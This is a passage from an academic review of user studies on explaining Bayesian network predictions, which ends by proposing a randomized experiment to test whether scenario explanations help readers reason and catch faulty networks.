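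A thesis by Orlowska shows why wrong advice needs a larger test. Clinicians considered whether to admit or discharge COVID-19 patients, using explanations from three tools, one of them a belief network. They followed the advice 86 percent of the time, although only half of the predictions were correct. If both figures cover the same cases, the clinicians followed at least 72 percent of the wrong predictions, even if they followed every correct one. The 86 percent combines all three tools, so it does not measure the effect of belief network explanations alone.

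### Satisfied readers and correct answers

Babakov and colleagues recruited 124 members of the public to judge explanations made of factor arguments, which follow paths from the findings to the target. They analysed answers from 88 of them and excluded the others, who had finished too quickly, submitted meaningless or AI-written answers, or got fewer than four of five questions right in a quiz on the basics.

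Each participant read about one car accident in which the findings supported different conclusions. They rated the network's prediction from 1 to 5, first without an explanation and then with one. Most found the prediction clear and justified without an explanation, but the vast majority also agreed that they needed one. After reading it, most agreed that the reasoning was clear and that the explanation helped them understand and increased their trust.

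These ratings do not measure how much the explanation helped, because participants rated different statements before and after reading it and there was no comparison group. The introduction had also told them why explanations are necessary, which may have encouraged them to agree that they needed one. Since nobody had to use the prediction, the study could not show whether the added trust was justified. Babakov and colleagues acknowledge that people might answer differently if they had to rely on a prediction in a high-stakes situation.

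The written comments are more informative. Several participants were confused because the text described one argument as "weakly" raising the likelihood of severe damage while the graph showed a large increase. Both were correct, because the phrase described one path and the graph showed the effect of all the evidence. Others asked where the initial probabilities came from, or why the program had grouped certain findings together. Some wanted a short summary that reconciled the conflicting findings, or the chance to change a finding and see the result. Scenarios would mainly meet the request for a summary.

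Nyberg and colleagues tested what readers could do with an explanation. They divided 124 participants into four groups of 30 to 32. One group saw verbal explanations of a network's reasoning, another saw coloured and animated diagrams, a third saw both, and a fourth saw the network without explanations. To prevent people from relying on common sense, the researchers used invented subjects, such as a skin condition called Dermascare. They also made two versions of each network with different correct answers.

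All three kinds of explanation raised the share of correct answers by 21 to 51 percentage points on questions about the effect of a finding, the paths through which it worked, and how one finding changed the effect of another. The improvement on the last type of question is encouraging for any method that has to convey explaining away. Babakov and colleagues had left it out of their introduction because they thought it might be too difficult for the public, although their accident cases involved it.

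However, participants could take many of these answers almost directly from the text or the colours. Nyberg and colleagues also asked three questions that required reasoning beyond what the explanation said. One was whether learning that someone had eaten a certain ice cream would make Dermascare more probable, when the explanation had not mentioned ice cream. It would, because people who ate it were more likely to have visited the beach linked to the disease. The researchers detected no benefit from explanations on these questions, and suggest that participants had too little training. Three questions are not many, but the result shows that readers who can find an answer in an explanation cannot necessarily reason with it.

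Ratings are a poor substitute for such questions. Participants who answered more questions correctly tended to rate the system as more usable, but the correlation was only 0.41, so each measure accounts for about 17 percent of the variation in the other. In the INSITE trial, trainees made fewer new mistakes when the advice came with explanations, but they were no more likely to call the advice helpful.

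*Enhancing Medical Decision Making with Bayesian Networks* (Butz, 2024) describes one survey that did include stories. The survey first appeared in *Investigating the understandability of XAI methods for enhanced user experience* (2022). Participants played a detective investigating the death of Mark, who had been at the scene with Jane and her knife. They read about the case in five forms, including Vlek and colleagues' scenario report, a verbal account of the most probable explanation and the plain network. For each form, they answered questions about how well they understood it, what confused them and what was missing.

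Butz deliberately measured whether people felt they understood, not whether they actually did. The setting may also have favoured stories, because a detective expects to reconstruct what happened and because Vlek and colleagues had built the network around scenarios. Each participant also read about the same death five times, so what they learned from one form could help them understand another.

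### A test for scenarios

A decisive test would randomly assign readers to three groups. All of them would get the same case description, findings and sheet of background facts. The first group would see only the posterior probabilities. The second would also see the scenarios for and against the conclusion, with the remainder for each side. The third would see the probabilities and a propagation trace. Each reader should see only one version, because someone who has learned from a trace how barking affects the probability of a cold could use that knowledge when reading scenarios.

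The cases should include some in which a short list of stories works well and others in which it could fail:

| Type of case | Example | Correct probability | Likely answer of a misled reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few stories are enough | Harry's cold after all the evidence | 0.45 | |
| The best pair misleads | Power failure on the stopped production line | 0.205 | About 0.91 |
| A vivid story is improbable | Mark falls on the knife that Jane dropped | 0.01 | Well above 0.01 |
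| The network is wrong | Harry's cold after the sneeze, with a faulty figure for the allergy | 0.52 | 0.92 |

The production line makes a good test because different ways of reading the list lead to very different answers. Someone who compares only the best pair will put the probability of a power failure at 0.197 / (0.197 + 0.0195), or 0.91, while someone who also considers the remainder will answer close to 0.2. Half of the scenario group could see a list without the remainders, to test whether printing them keeps readers from overestimating the probability.

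The researchers should make the story vivid by changing only the wording, because adding a motive or another event would also change its probability. Some readers would see the fall onto the knife as a connected narrative, and others would see the same events as a plain list. Jurors' sensitivity to the order of evidence suggests that the narrative may seem more probable. Any difference between the two groups' estimates would measure how much the presentation had influenced them.

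In the last case, the network gives a cat only a 0.08 chance of setting off Harry's allergy, while the background sheet correctly gives 0.8. The error raises the probability of a cold from 0.52 to 0.92. A trace that showed only signs would not change. The list of scenarios would give the story with a cat and no cold a probability of 0.08 instead of 0.48, which a careful reader could question. A second faulty network should omit a cause that appears on the background sheet, such as pepper. That error is probably harder to catch with scenarios.

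Readers should estimate the target's probability twice. The program should hide the posterior the first time, so that readers can't copy it, and show it the second time, so that the researchers can see whether a persuasive story still pulls their estimates away from it. The researchers should score both estimates against the posterior from the correct network. Scoring them against the outcomes of a handful of cases would repeat the problem in Šutovský's study, unless those cases matched the stated priors.

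The questions about new evidence should require some reasoning, and they should not all favour the same form of explanation. For example, the researchers could ask how seeing a cat after the barking would change the probability of a cold. Readers of scenarios can work this out by crossing out a story. The researchers could also ask how that probability would change if Harry learned that the dog was never allowed near the marked furniture. It would fall to 0.23 because the dog could no longer account for the paw marks. A trace should help more with this question because it gives the reason the dog mattered.

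To measure how well readers detect errors, the test must also include correct networks. Otherwise, someone who distrusted every network would get a perfect score. Suppose readers of scenarios reject 60 percent of the wrong networks and 50 percent of the right ones, while readers of numbers alone reject 40 and 10 percent. The scenarios would have helped people catch more errors, but mainly by making them more suspicious. The gap between rejection rates for wrong and right networks would be only 10 points with scenarios, compared with 30 with numbers alone.

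The researchers should also record satisfaction, confidence and reading time. Confidence is most useful when compared with accuracy, since readers should be less confident when their answers are wrong. If scenarios increase satisfaction and trust without helping readers predict the effect of new evidence or catch errors, they could do harm wherever the network might be wrong.

Participants need a reason to answer carefully. Nyberg and colleagues paid 25 pence for each correct answer, and Šutovský suggested recruiting public health officials, who know the consequences of a mistake. A first test could use paid volunteers and invented diseases, and a smaller second test could use physicians or others who would use the network.

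The number of participants depends on the difference the researchers want to detect. If each person judges one wrong network, a test needs about 95 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the share of errors caught from 40 to 60 percent. Giving each person several wrong cases would reduce that number, but not proportionally, because one person's answers tend to be similar. Showing that scenarios are almost as good as traces takes more people than showing a large difference. If readers in fact catch about half the errors with either form, the researchers would need about 310 people in each of those two groups to rule out that readers catch 10 percentage points fewer errors with scenarios.
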